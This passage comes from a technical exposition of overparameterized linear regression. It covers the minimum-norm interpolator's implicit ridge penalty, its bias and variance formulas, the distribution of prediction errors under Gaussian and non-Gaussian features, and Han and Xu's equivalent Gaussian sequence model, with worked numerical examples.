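Σ_j λ_j/(λ_j + κ) = n.

The left side falls from p to zero as κ increases from zero to infinity, so for p > n the equation has exactly one positive solution. For isotropic features, κ = c − 1, which agrees with ‖r_i‖² ≈ p − n.

On average over training sets, the interpolator keeps a fraction λ_j/(λ_j + κ) of the coefficient θ_j. Ridge regression with unlimited data and penalty κ would keep the same fraction, which is why κ is an implicit ridge. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2024) describes the general rule that one can replace the random sample covariance with the true Σ in such calculations if one also rescales the ridge penalty. For p > n, the rescaled penalty stays positive even when the original penalty goes to zero.

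### The general formulas

The risk needs one more step. Write θ̂ = Xᵀw with w = K⁻¹y, and separate what direction j contributes to the labels, √λ_j θ_j g_j, from the rest, y_(j). The Sherman–Morrison formula then gives

θ̂_j ≈ [λ_j/(λ_j + κ)] θ_j + [κ/(λ_j + κ)] √λ_j g_jᵀK_j⁻¹y_(j).

The second term has mean zero, and its variance is proportional to ‖K_j⁻¹y_(j)‖², which is close to ‖w‖² for almost all j. To find ‖w‖², let e_i be the leave-one-out residual, which is the error on sample i of the model fitted without it. Adding sample i moves the estimate by e_i r_i/‖r_i‖². The estimate had no x_i term before this step, so the coefficient of x_i is w_i = e_i/‖r_i‖² ≈ e_i/(nκ). Sample i is new to the model fitted without it, so the mean square of e_i is about σ² + R, and ‖w‖² ≈ (σ² + R)/(nκ²).

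Weighting the squared error in each coefficient by λ_j and adding up gives

R ≈ κ² Σ_j λ_jθ_j²/(λ_j + κ)² + (df2/n)(σ² + R), with df2 = Σ_j λ_j²/(λ_j + κ)².

R appears on both sides because the signal that the model misses disturbs its estimates in the same way as label noise. Solving for R and separating the part proportional to σ² gives

V = σ² df2/(n − df2),

B = κ² Σ_j λ_jθ_j²/(λ_j + κ)² / (1 − df2/n).

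For isotropic features, df2 = n/c and the formulas reduce to the earlier limits. Since every fraction λ_j/(λ_j + κ) is below one, df2 is below n. As p falls to n, κ goes to zero and df2 approaches n, so V peaks at the threshold for any invertible Σ.

The expression for V is also the limiting variance of ordinary least squares with df2 features. In the running example, fitting 2n features exactly is as noisy as fitting n/2 features in the usual way. *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) bases a measure of model complexity on a similar comparison, but matches the gap between test and training error instead of the test error alone. For a model trained on pure noise, this gives 0.59n features in the running example instead of n/2, because the interpolator has zero training error and so a wider gap than least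 squares with the same test error. The classical count of degrees of freedom is n for every interpolator, whether it predicts well or badly.

According to Patil and colleagues, Sollich first derived the formula heuristically in 2001, for Gaussian processes, and others rederived it with methods from statistical physics and random matrix theory.

### Unequal variances

Unequal feature variances can only raise V for a given c. The p fractions λ_j/(λ_j + κ) add up to n, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the sum of their squares, df2, is at least n²/p, with equality only when all λ_j are equal. Hence, up to the error of the approximation, V is at least σ²/(c − 1) for every covariance matrix, which is σ² when p = 2n. V can be small only if p is much larger than n, and even then it may tend to zero (benign overfitting), a positive constant (tempered) or infinity (catastrophic), depending on the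 eigenvalues.

The effect on B depends on where the signal lies. Take p = 2n and σ² = 1, and let a quarter of the directions have variance 8/3 and the others 4/9, so that the average variance is still one. Then κ = 2/3. The model keeps 80% of each coefficient in the high-variance directions and 40% in the others. The variance V is 1.27, up from 1. With θᵀΣθ = 1, as in the running example, the risk is:

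| Location of the signal | B | V | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| high-variance directions | 0.09 | 1.27 | 1.36 |
| low-variance directions | 0.82 | 1.27 | 2.09 |
| isotropic features | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

If θ has no preferred direction, B simplifies to κ‖θ‖²/c, as Hastie and colleagues find in their own notation. Here B is ‖θ‖²/3, compared with ‖θ‖²/2 for isotropic features. When the average variance is one, Jensen's inequality gives κ ≤ c − 1, so unequal variances lower B for a typical θ and raise V.

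Hastie and colleagues also give a model in which the risk keeps falling as p grows. The labels depend on d hidden variables, and each feature is a noisy measurement of a combination of them, so each new feature helps to average out the measurement noise. Σ has d large eigenvalues that grow in proportion to p, and the signal lies along them. As p goes to infinity with n and d fixed, κ also grows in proportion to p, so the fraction of the signal that the interpolator keeps stays constant. With n = 400, d = 20 and equal amounts of signal and noise in each feature, the formulas above give a fraction of 0.95 and V ≈ 0.05σ², which is close to what ordinary least squares on the 20 hidden variables would achieve.

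### What has been proved

The derivation of κ replaced several random quantities by their means. Hastie and colleagues justify the result in the proportional regime. They assume that x = Σ^{1/2}z, where z has independent entries with bounded moments of every order, that the eigenvalues of Σ are bounded and stay away from zero, and that p/n is bounded and stays away from one. With probability at least 1 − Cn^(−D), for any chosen D, B differs from its formula by at most C‖θ‖²n^(−1/7), and V by at most Cn^(−1/7). The bounds hold at finite n and don't require p/n or the eigenvalue distribution to converge.

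The rate n^(−1/7) is slow, and at n = 10,000 it is still 0.27 before multiplying by the unknown constant C. Hastie and colleagues expect the true error to be of order n^(−1/2) and prove this rate for ridge regression with a fixed penalty. In their simulations, the formulas are already accurate at n = 200.

An additive bound is also uninformative when the quantity itself is small, as B can be when the signal lies along a few strong directions. Cheng and Montanari (2022), in *Dimension free ridge regression*, instead prove multiplicative bounds, which show that B and V equal their formulas times a factor close to one. For the interpolator in the proportional regime with sub-Gaussian features, the relative error is of order n^(−1/14) for V and n^(−1/28) for B. These exponents are even smaller, and Cheng and Montanari do not expect them to be optimal.

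The small exponents come from the method of proof. Cheng and Montanari first treat ridge regression with a positive penalty, where the relative error for V is nearly of order 1/n. They then compare the interpolator with ridge regression at a small penalty. As the penalty shrinks, the error bound for ridge regression grows while the gap between the estimators closes, so the final rate is a compromise between these two errors.

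Their approach also works outside the proportional regime, including for infinitely many features. The formula for V then holds with relative error of order n^(−1/15), assuming that the eigenvalues of Σ decay no faster than a power law, that κ is at most λ_n times a power of log n, and that the sum of the eigenvalues beyond the n-th is at most nλ_n times such a power. They do not obtain a matching result for B, because their error term is larger than their upper bound on B. For infinitely many features, the interpolator's bias formula is therefore supported only by the heuristic argument and simulations. Cheng and Montanari ran 20 trials at each sample size with power-law eigenvalues, and found both formulas accurate in cases their theorems do not cover.

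### Scaling the interpolator up

With isotropic features, multiplying the interpolator by a number s > 1 never improves it, even though it shrinks every coefficient towards zero on average. If the labels have no noise, θ̂ = Pθ is the projection of θ onto the span, and no multiple of it is closer to θ. In the running example, the missing half of the signal is orthogonal to the half that is recovered, so scaling cannot restore it. Noise makes the best factor smaller than one. In the running example it is 1/3, which lowers the risk from 1.5 to 0.83. Ridge regression with the best penalty, η = 2, reaches 0.78.

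Freeman (2025), in *Shrinkage to Infinity*, shows that the opposite can happen when the variances are unequal. For any Σ, the best factor is

s* = E[θ̂ᵀΣθ]/E[θ̂ᵀΣθ̂].

Writing f_j = λ_j/(λ_j + κ) for the fraction that the model keeps, the approximations above turn the condition s* > 1 into

Σ_j λ_jθ_j² f_j(1 − f_j) > (df2/n)(σ² + R).

The left side measures the signal that the fitted model captures in the right direction but with too small a magnitude. The right side is the variance of the random errors in the estimate, which would grow if the estimate were scaled up.

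Freeman's theorem makes this precise for Gaussian features when p/n goes to infinity. Scale the problem so that the average variance is one and θᵀΣθ = 1. The main condition is

θᵀΣ²θ > (1 + σ²) tr(Σ²)/p,

where σ² may be replaced by an upper bound on the noise variance. The same inequality follows from the one above when all λ_j are small compared with p/n, since then κ ≈ p/n and R ≈ 1. It requires the signal to lie mainly along high-variance directions, by a margin that grows with the noise. Isotropic features violate it for any σ² > 0. Freeman also requires the largest eigenvalue of Σ to be at most p/(32n) and puts a very weak lower bound on the smallest one. For large n, every factor between 1 and 2s* − 1 then lowers the expected test error.

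The gain can be large. Suppose the signal lies in n directions with variance p/(32n), the other p − n directions share the remaining variance equally, and σ² = 1. As p/n goes to infinity, the formulas above give κ ≈ p/n, so the interpolator keeps only 3% of the signal and has risk 0.94, only slightly better than predicting zero. The best factor, about 11, lowers the risk to 0.66.

In other cases the gain vanishes as n grows. Freeman gives a second set of conditions under which the scaled estimator's error is smaller by a fixed proportion. Some eigenvalues must be of order p/n, and a fixed share of the signal's variance must lie in the corresponding directions. The theorem's constants limit it to very strong shrinkage, because they force (n/p)θᵀΣ²θ, roughly the fraction of the signal that the interpolator keeps, to be below 1/216.

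A negative ridge penalty also counteracts shrinkage and tends to help in similar settings. It enlarges the estimate most in the directions where the training inputs vary least, whereas scaling enlarges it equally in all directions. Patil and colleagues point out that a negative penalty is possible because κ is positive at zero penalty, which leaves room to reduce it.

The best factor depends on the unknown θ, so Freeman estimates the factor by setting aside some samples and regressing their labels on the predictions. To make the estimate reliable, Freeman replaces the interpolator with a sum of interpolators, each fitted to a separate part of the remaining data. In simulations, scaling up also helped with chi-squared, Laplace and exponential features, which the theorems do not cover. Earlier work had found a negative penalty to be best on a real data set with 2,000 constructed features. On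 that data set, the scaled interpolator had a slightly lower test error than the best negative penalty (p = 0.03). On another data set from the same work, a positive penalty was best, and scaling up did not help.

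## New test points: the distribution of errors from one trained model

The limits of B and V give the mean squared error of the predictions at new inputs. Someone who uses a single trained model also needs to know how often large errors occur, which depends on the whole distribution of errors. *Estimating Functionals of the Out-of-Sample Error Distribution in High-Dimensional Ridge Regression* (Patil, Rinaldo and Tibshirani, 2022) studies this distribution for ridge regression, where earlier work had concentrated on the mean squared error. With Gaussian features, the mean squared error determines the whole distribution.

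### An exact normal law for Gaussian features

After training, θ̂ is a fixed vector, and the error at a new input, x0ᵀ(θ̂ − θ), is a weighted sum of the entries of x0. If x0 has the distribution N(0, Σ) and is independent of the training data, every such sum is normal. Given the trained model, therefore,

x0ᵀ(θ̂ − θ) ~ N(0, R(θ̂)), with R(θ̂) = (θ̂ − θ)ᵀΣ(θ̂ − θ).

The variance R(θ̂) is this model's excess risk, and R is its average over the label noise. The law is exact for every n and p. It holds for any way of computing θ̂ and any distribution of the training inputs and label noise, because only x0 has to be Gaussian.

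R(θ̂) differs from model to model because each model fits different noise. In the running example with Gaussian noise and n = 100, the standard deviation of R(θ̂) is about 0.2 for given training inputs, so the errors of one model might have variance 1.3 and those of another 1.7. This standard deviation shrinks like 2/√n. For Gaussian features, Han and Xu prove that R(θ̂) converges to its limit for every θ in the unit ball, with a failure probability that falls exponentially in p. They assume that the noise is sub-Gaussian, that the ratio c is bounded away from one, and that the eigenvalues of Σ and the average of their inverses are bounded.

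The distribution of errors across test points then tends to N(0, B + V). In the running example this is N(0, 1.5), so 95% of predictions fall within 2.40 of the true regression value.

The limiting distribution of errors is the same for almost every training set, so pooling the errors of many models gives the same limit. Steinberger and Leeb (2018), in *Conditional predictive inference for high-dimensional stable algorithms*, point out that this holds for suitable estimators in linear models even when p and n are of the same order.

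### The noise in the new label

The error against the new label is y0 − x0ᵀθ̂ = ε0 − x0ᵀ(θ̂ − θ), where ε0 is the noise in that label. The two terms are independent, so the variance is R(θ̂) + σ², or about 2.5 in the running example. By Cramér's theorem on sums of independent variables, the error is Gaussian only if ε0 is. *Leave-one-out prediction intervals in linear regression models with many variables* (Steinberger and Leeb, 2016) shows that, under almost no assumptions on the noise, the limiting distribution is that of a Gaussian plus an independent draw of the label noise.

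Suppose the noise is +1 or −1 with equal probability. In the running example, the total error is then an equal mixture of N(1, 1.5) and N(−1, 1.5). The mixture has a single peak because the two normal curves are wide enough to merge. Its kurtosis, the mean fourth power divided by the squared variance, is 2.68, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. As R shrinks, the distribution of total errors gets closer to that of the label noise, and two peaks appear once R falls below σ².

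### Features that are independent but not Gaussian

Now let x0 = Σ^{1/2}z, where the entries of z are independent with mean zero and variance one but need not be Gaussian. Define the error vector h = Σ^{1/2}(θ̂ − θ), whose squared length is R(θ̂). The error is

x0ᵀ(θ̂ − θ) = Σ_j h_j z_j.

The argument for label noise with fixed inputs carries over, with the p entries of z as the random terms, so h has to be spread over the coordinates. For identically distributed entries, the condition for a normal limit is

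max_j |h_j| / ‖h‖ → 0.

It is necessary unless the entries of z are Gaussian. Steinberger and Leeb use the nearly equivalent requirement that ‖h‖_{2+δ}/‖h‖ tends to zero for some δ between 0 and 2, where ‖h‖_{2+δ} is the norm built from (2+δ)-th powers. They verify it for least squares with p < n.

For the interpolator, the condition follows from a result of Han and Xu on delocalisation, which means that no coordinate of the error vector carries more than a vanishing share of its length. In the notation used here, they show that for any ϑ between 0 and 1/2

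max_j |h_j| ≤ C p^(−1/2+ϑ)

with probability at least 1 − Cp^(−100). A perfectly even error vector would have entries of size √(R/p), so the bound is close to the best possible. The assumptions are independent sub-Gaussian entries of z, sub-Gaussian noise, eigenvalues of Σ between two positive constants, and a ratio c that stays away from one. Han and Xu also need this bound to extend their theorem on the distribution of θ̂ from Gaussian to sub-Gaussian features.

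The bound holds for all θ in the unit ball except a set that takes up at most C exp(−p^(2ϑ)/C) of the ball's volume. This share is tiny because a typical point of a high-dimensional ball has only small coordinates. With p = 200, fewer than one point in ten billion has any coordinate above 1/2 in absolute value. But volume is a poor guide to which signals occur in practice, and a signal that depends on a few features is one of the exceptions.

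Take isotropic features with values ±1, and let only the first feature matter, so that θ = (1, 0, …, 0). On average the interpolator recovers a fraction 1/c of this coefficient, which leaves h_1 close to −(1 − 1/c). The other coordinates are small, and their sum behaves like a Gaussian. With σ² = 1, the error is approximately

- −0.5 z_1 + N(0, 1.25) for c = 2, with kurtosis 2.94;
- −0.9 z_1 + N(0, 0.20) for c = 10, with kurtosis 1.72.

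The first distribution is hard to tell from a normal one. The second has two clear peaks, because a single feature accounts for 80% of the variance. A signal of the same length spread evenly over all features gives N(0, 1.5) and N(0, 1.01), which have the same variances. The two signals have the same risk in each case, because the risk depends only on the length of h.

*Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* (Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect for a broad class of regularised estimators. The prediction at a new input behaves like x0ᵀμ* plus an independent Gaussian, where μ* is the average of the estimate over training sets, so it is Gaussian in the limit only if x0ᵀμ* is. The result rests partly on a conjecture and needs a positive penalty, so it does not strictly cover the interpolator.

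In a simulation of ridge regression with 50 samples and 30 features, each with a two-peaked distribution, the predictions were visibly non-Gaussian, but the average error matched the value predicted for Gaussian features. Mixing absolute error into the squared loss made the average error depart from the Gaussian value too. A classifier's scores on MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits, also departed from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance.

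### Inputs with a random scale

If all the features of an input share a random scale, the errors across test points are not normally distributed, even when the error vector is spread evenly over its coordinates. Let x0 = √w z, where z has the distribution N(0, Σ) and w is an independent positive random number with mean one. The covariance of x0 is still Σ. Given w, the error is N(0, wR(θ̂)), so across test points the errors follow a mixture of Gaussians with different variances. With Σ = I, the features are uncorrelated but not independent, because a large magnitude in one feature makes a large w more likely, and so large magnitudes in the others.

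Suppose w is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The kurtosis is

3 E[w²]/(E[w])² = 3 × 1.25 = 3.75.

Errors larger than three times their root mean square occur in 0.72% of cases, compared with 0.27% for a normal distribution. The usual range of ±1.96 root mean squares contains 94% of the errors overall, but 99.4% at inputs with w = 0.5 and only 89% at inputs with w = 1.5. In high dimensions, w can be estimated from the input, because ‖x0‖² is close to wp for isotropic features. With p = 200, ‖x0‖² is about 100 or about 300, and the two groups hardly overlap. A user could therefore attach wider error bars to inputs with larger norms.

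If the training inputs have random scales too, the risk also changes. Rescaling an input doesn't change the span of the training inputs, so B stays the same for isotropic features. But fitting √w_i z_iᵀb = y_i exactly is the same as fitting z_iᵀb = y_i/√w_i, which divides the noise in label i by √w_i. With Gaussian z this gives

V → σ² E[1/w]/(c − 1).

When w has mean one, E[1/w] is at least one by Jensen's inequality, so random scales can only raise V. If w is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, E[1/w] is 4/3, and the risk in the running example rises from 1.5 to 1.83. The errors then follow a mixture of N(0, 0.92) and N(0, 2.75).

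The multivariate t distribution with three degrees of freedom is a more extreme case, which researchers use to model heavy-tailed data such as financial returns. With the features scaled to unit variance, it corresponds to w = 1/χ²₃, where χ²₃ is a sum of three squared standard normals. Then E[1/w] = 3, so V triples and the risk in the running example is 3.5. Across test points, the errors follow a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, multiplied by √(R/3). Its kurtosis is infinite, and 1.4% of errors exceed three times their root mean square in absolute value, about five times the rate for a normal distribution.

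These cases show that the covariance of the features does not determine the risk, even for squared loss. El Karoui found this for ridge regression. *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures* (2024) summarises the result: the limiting error depends on the distribution of the scale but not on that of the standardised features. Lei and colleagues cite related work by El Karoui on robust regression and conclude that studies restricted to Gaussian-like features are of "very limited statistical interest". That judgement is harsh for data whose inputs have similar lengths, but the Gaussian formulas are unreliable when the lengths vary a lot. *High-dimensional robust regression under heavy-tailed data* (2023) gives exact asymptotics for features that are Gaussian with a random variance, so the theory can handle such data once it includes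 the distribution of the scale.

### Dependent training samples

Dependence between training samples changes the variance of the errors but not their normal shape, as long as the new input is Gaussian and independent of the training data. Suppose the features are isotropic and each input repeats part of the previous one, x_i = ρx_{i−1} + √(1 − ρ²) z_i. The span argument applies again, so B stays the same, while the average of V becomes σ² tr(A⁻¹)/(p − n − 1), where A is the n × n matrix of correlations between samples. For this series, tr(A⁻¹)/n tends to (1 + ρ²)/(1 − ρ²). With ρ = 0.5, V rises from 1 to 1.67 in the running example, and the errors tend to N(0, 2.17). If instead every pair of samples has correlation 0.5, V doubles to 2.

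The normal law also survives when the new input is the next one in the series, but its centre moves. The model's error at the last training input x_n is ε_n, so at x0 = ρx_n + √(1 − ρ²) z0 the error is

ρε_n + √(1 − ρ²) z0ᵀ(θ̂ − θ).

Over all possible next inputs, the errors of this one model centre on ρε_n instead of zero.

*Asymptotics of Linear Regression with Linearly Dependent Data* (2024) proves that replacing sub-Gaussian underlying entries with Gaussian ones leaves the limiting estimation error of ridge regression unchanged, even when fixed matrices mix both the samples and the features. Luo, Li and Sur (2024), in *ROTI-GCV*, cover heavy tails and dependence together. They study feature matrices whose distribution stays the same under any rotation of the feature space, which include the series above and the multivariate t, and show that the risk of ridge regression depends on the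 inputs only through the singular values of X. As the penalty goes to zero, their formula gives B = (1 − 1/c)‖θ‖² and V = σ² Σ_r 1/s_r², although their proof covers only positive penalties. They also show that a standard form of cross-validation gives inaccurate estimates of the risk on such data.

Coefficient errors can be close to normal even when the inputs are heavy-tailed. Li and Sur (2023), in *Spectrum-Aware Debiasing*, simulated five kinds of dependent or heavy-tailed data with n = 500 and p = 1,000, including the t distribution above. They fitted an elastic net, which combines the ridge and lasso penalties, and then corrected the estimates for shrinkage. The histograms of the coefficient errors were clearly not normal after a standard correction, but were close to normal in all five cases after a correction based on the eigenvalues of XᵀX. Prediction errors are still heavy-tailed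 when the inputs are, because the scale of each new input multiplies the whole error.

### Zero on average, shifted at each input

The errors of one model average to zero across test points, but the prediction at a particular input can be biased. In the running example, the average error at a fixed x0 over repeated training sets is −x0ᵀθ/2, which has the opposite sign to the true value. The positive and negative shifts cancel across test points.

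The shift is also visible in the errors of a single model. For Gaussian features, the true value x0ᵀθ and the error x0ᵀ(θ̂ − θ) are jointly normal across test points, with covariance θᵀ(θ̂ − θ), which tends to −1/2 in the running example. Among test points with true value t, the errors therefore follow N(−t/2, 1.25). The range of ±2.40, which contains 95% of all errors, performs very differently from one group to another:

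| True value x0ᵀθ | Mean error | Share of errors within ±2.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 97% |
| 1 | −0.5 | 95% |
| 2 | −1 | 89% |
| 3 | −1.5 | 79% |

The range fails most often for the largest true values, which may be the ones that matter most to the user.

How much of the error counts as a shift depends on what stays fixed. Over repeated training sets, shifts contribute 0.25 to the variance of 1.5, and random scatter contributes the other 1.25. If the training inputs stay fixed and only the label noise varies, shifts contribute B = 0.5 and scatter contributes V = 1. If the trained model is also fixed, the error at a given x0 is the same every time.

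## Random training inputs: the equivalent ridge estimator with Gaussian noise

When each run draws new training inputs and label noise, the prediction at a fixed x0 varies around an average that does not depend on a particular X. For isotropic Gaussian features, this average is (n/p)x0ᵀθ by symmetry. Symmetry is not enough when the variances are unequal, because P depends on X in a complicated way. Han and Xu show that a much simpler random vector can often replace θ̂. This vector is the ridge estimate in a problem where each coefficient has its own noisy measurement.

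### The equivalent problem

In the classical case, with many samples and few features, XᵀX/n is close to Σ, and the central limit theorem makes the least-squares estimate approximately θ + (σ/√n)Σ^{−1/2}g, where g is a vector of p independent standard Gaussians. Someone who observed the vector

z = Σ^{1/2}θ + (σ/√n) g

and solved Σ^{1/2}b = z for b would get an estimate with the same distribution. This is a Gaussian sequence model. In the coordinates given by the eigenvectors of Σ, its j-th entry is √λ_j θ_j plus independent noise, so no random matrix mixes the coefficients.

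When p > n, the same kind of model describes the minimum-norm interpolator after two changes. The noise level rises from σ/√n to some larger s, and a ridge penalty κ enters the fit:

θ̃ = argmin_b ½‖Σ^{1/2}b − z‖² + (κ/2)‖b‖² = (Σ + κI)⁻¹Σ^{1/2}(Σ^{1/2}θ + s g).

The numbers s and κ solve two equations, which Han and Xu call fixed-point equations because θ̃ itself depends on s and κ:

n s² = σ² + E‖Σ^{1/2}(θ̃ − θ)‖²,

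Σ_j λ_j/(λ_j + κ) = n.

The equation for κ is the one that defines the implicit ridge. In the equation for s, the expectation is the excess risk of θ̃, so s² = (σ² + R)/n. The noise in the equivalent problem therefore has the variance of a test error, σ² + R, instead of the variance of the label noise, σ². The signal the model misses acts as additional noise, as in the leave-one-out argument for the limiting risk.

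Han and Xu write the two equations as φγ² = σ² + E err and φ = (1/p) tr((Σ + τI)⁻¹Σ), where φ = n/p, τ = κ, γ² = ps² and err is the squared error ‖Σ^{1/2}(θ̃ − θ)‖². They also treat ridge regression with a positive penalty η. With η scaled as in the opening section, the effective ridge κ_η solves Σ_j λ_j/(λ_j + κ_η) = n(1 − η/κ_η), which reduces to the equation for κ at η = 0.

Solving the equation for s gives

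s² = [σ² + κ² Σ_j λ_jθ_j²/(λ_j + κ)²] / (n − df2).

In the running example κ = 1 and df2 = n/2, so s² = (1 + 0.25)/(n/2) = 2.5/n, which agrees with R = 1.5. The estimate is θ̃ = (θ + s g)/2. With n = 100 and p = 200, each estimated coefficient has standard deviation 0.079. If the signal is spread evenly, every true coefficient has size 0.071 and its estimate has a mean of size 0.035, so the standard deviation is more than twice the size of the mean.

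The heuristic derivation of κ already gave this mean and variance for each coefficient separately. Han and Xu describe all p coefficients jointly, as a Gaussian vector with independent entries in the eigenvector coordinates.

### The implied law of a prediction

Replacing θ̂ by θ̃ at a test point x0 gives

x0ᵀθ̃ ~ N(x0ᵀ(Σ + κI)⁻¹Σθ, s² x0ᵀΣ(Σ + κI)⁻²x0).

With fixed inputs, the centre was x0ᵀPθ and the variance was σ²‖a‖², both functions of X. Here neither depends on X, and the variance includes the effect of drawing different training inputs.

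In the running example, the mean prediction is half the true value. The variance is s²‖x0‖²/4, which is 1.25 for an input of typical squared length p. If the true value at x0 is 2, the predictions follow N(1, 1.25), so about 19% of training sets give a prediction above 2 and another 19% give a negative one.

With unequal variances the shrinkage depends on where x0 points, through the fractions λ_j/(λ_j + κ).

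### Shift, training inputs and label noise

Averaged over test inputs, the squared error of θ̃ is the sum of a squared shift, κ² Σ_j λ_jθ_j²/(λ_j + κ)², and a variance, s² df2. These are the 0.25 and 1.25 found earlier for the running example. Label noise contributes V to the variance. Subtracting V from s² df2 leaves (df2/n)B, and the squared shift is (1 − df2/n)B, so

R = (1 − df2/n)B + (df2/n)B + V.

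Here (df2/n)B is the variance that comes from the training inputs. For isotropic features df2/n = 1/c, and with ‖θ‖² = σ² = 1 the parts are:

| c = p/n | Squared shift | Training inputs | Label noise | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 10 | 10.09 |
| 1.5 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 2 | 2.33 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 1.01 |

The bias term B = 0.5 combines two effects because it treats the training inputs as fixed. For fixed inputs, the estimate averaged over label noise is Pθ, which in the running example has half the squared length of θ. Pθ is the sum of a part along θ, which is close to θ/2 in every training set, and a part orthogonal to θ, which also has length 1/2 but changes direction from one training set to the next. The missing vector (I − P)θ therefore has squared length 1/4 + 1/4. Both terms count as bias when X is fixed, because averaging over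 label noise removes neither. Averaging over the inputs as well cancels the orthogonal part, so its 1/4 counts as variance.

In *Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces*, Kur and Pathak use this split for isotropic Gaussian features and general norms, separating shrinkage along the signal, bias orthogonal to it and variance from label noise.

Papers define "bias" and "variance" differently. Hastie and colleagues condition on the inputs, so their bias is B, while *Bias-variance decomposition of overparameterized regression with random linear features* (2022) averages over inputs and noise together. Atanasov and colleagues also average over both, and their squared bias is the squared shift above. Under this convention, there is variance even when the labels have no noise. This variance can be large in random-feature models, where a random initialisation also chooses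 the features. *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2020) attributes a divergence at the interpolation threshold, which occurs even without label noise, to an interaction between the sampled data and the initialisation.

The split matters when averaging several models. In the running example, the average of M interpolators has risk 0.5 + 1/M if they share their inputs but have independent label noise, and 0.25 + 1.25/M if each has its own data set. With M = 5 these risks are 0.7 and 0.5. Ordinary least squares on the pooled data, with 5n samples and 2n features, has risk 0.67, which is worse here than averaging five interpolators that were each fitted to a fifth of the data. Least squares has no shift, but it also lacks the shrinkage that helps when the signal is this weak.

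### The theorems

Han and Xu compare θ̂ and θ̃ through 1-Lipschitz functions g, whose values at two points differ by no more than the distance between the points. Each coordinate of θ̃ has a standard deviation of order n^(−1/2), and because θ̃ is Gaussian, the standard deviation of g(θ̃) is also at most of this order. So g(θ̃) is almost constant, and Han and Xu prove that g(θ̂) is close to the same constant.

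For Gaussian features, their Theorem 2.2 assumes that, for some constant K:

- p/n lies between 1 + 1/K and K;
- the largest eigenvalue of Σ and the average of the 1/λ_j are at most K;
- the noise terms are independent and sub-Gaussian, with σ² between 1/K and K;
- ‖θ‖ is at most 1, or at most any other fixed bound.

Then for every 1-Lipschitz g and every ε up to 1/2,

P(|g(θ̂) − E g(θ̃)| ≥ ε) ≤ C p exp(−pε⁴/C),

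where C depends only on K. The condition on the inverse eigenvalues keeps κ away from zero. Since n = p − κ Σ_j 1/(λ_j + κ), which is at least p − κ Σ_j 1/λ_j, κ is at least (p − n)/Σ_j(1/λ_j).

The failure probability falls exponentially in p for fixed ε, but the bound is loose for small ε because it depends on ε⁴. Even with C = 1, a failure probability of 5% requires ε = 0.45 at p = 200 and ε = 0.06 at p = 1,000,000.

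Theorem 2.3 covers features of the form x = Σ^{1/2}z, where z has independent sub-Gaussian entries. It needs every eigenvalue of Σ to lie between 1/K and K. Like the delocalisation result, it also leaves out a set of signals that takes up a tiny share of the unit ball and includes sparse ones. For any chosen ϑ between 0 and 1/18, the bound for the remaining signals is

P(|g(θ̂) − E g(θ̃)| ≥ ε) ≤ C ε^(−13) p^(−1/6+3ϑ).

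The bound guarantees convergence but has little numerical value. With C = 1, ε = 1/2 and ϑ close to zero, it drops below one only when p exceeds 2⁷⁸, or about 3 × 10²³. Han and Xu attribute the slow polynomial rate to the comparison inequalities in the proof and expect that an exponential rate would need different methods.

For some functions the exclusion is unnecessary: the limits that Hastie and colleagues prove for B and V hold for every θ.

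In both theorems, the bound covers all ridge penalties from zero up to K at once, each with its own s and κ. For penalties bounded away from zero, Han and Xu also find the law of the training residuals. The residual on sample i behaves like

(η/κ_η)(ε_i − √R_η h_i),

where R_η is the excess risk at penalty η and the h_i are independent standard Gaussians. A training residual is thus distributed like a test error shrunk by the factor η/κ_η, which goes to zero with the penalty. Its law depends on the distribution of the label noise, so Gaussian noise cannot replace the actual noise here, and Han and Xu state the result with the noise held fixed.

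### Averages over coefficients

One function that fits the theorems is the distance ‖Σ^{1/2}(b − θ)‖, up to a constant factor, which gives the convergence of R(θ̂) described earlier. The theorems also cover averages over coordinates. If f is a 1-Lipschitz function of one variable, then

g(b) = (1/p) Σ_j f(√p b_j)

is 1-Lipschitz in b. Choosing f to approximate a step function gives the proportion of coefficients below a given threshold, and hence the histogram of all p coefficients. In the running example with an evenly spread positive signal, the scaled true coefficients √p θ_j all equal 1, and the histogram of the scaled estimates tends to N(0.5, 1.25). About 33% of the estimates have the wrong sign.

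Chang, Li and colleagues had earlier derived a limiting law of this kind for Gaussian features in *Provable Benefits of Overparameterization in Model Compression*. The version restated in *Towards Sample-efficient Overparameterized Meta-learning* (2022) assumes that Σ is diagonal with eigenvalues between two positive constants, and that p/n is fixed above one. Chang and colleagues used the law to study pruning, which sets the smallest coefficients of a trained model to zero. In one case, n = 0.3p, all true coefficients are equal, and a tenth of the features have variance 25 while the rest have variance 1. They fitted the interpolator to all p features and kept the tenth of the coefficients that were largest when multiplied by their features' standard deviations. The pruned model had a lower risk than least squares on the best tenth of the features, chosen with knowledge of the true model.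 Refitting the kept coefficients increased the risk. Neither comparison can be derived from the full model's risk alone, because pruning depends on the sizes of individual coefficients.

Another application is the ℓ_q risk, ‖θ̂ − θ‖_q, where ‖u‖_q = (Σ_j |u_j|^q)^(1/q). For q = 2, random matrix methods give the risk from the eigenvalues of XXᵀ, but for other q the singular vectors of X matter too. When q lies between 1 and 2, the norm is Lipschitz after scaling by p^(1/2−1/q), and the theorems apply directly. For q > 2, the argument also needs delocalisation, because one large coordinate could dominate the sum.

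For most signals, Han and Xu give a closed formula in which the coefficient errors look Gaussian. In the running example, the mean absolute value of √p(θ̂_j − θ_j) across coordinates is √1.5 × 0.80 = 0.98. Estimating every coefficient as zero gives 0.80, so it is more accurate by this measure too.

They also allow a weighting matrix A in front of the error, which covers test inputs with a different covariance from the training inputs. If the test covariance is Σ′, the equivalent model gives the risk

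κ² θᵀ(Σ + κI)⁻¹Σ′(Σ + κI)⁻¹θ + s² tr(Σ′Σ(Σ + κI)⁻²).

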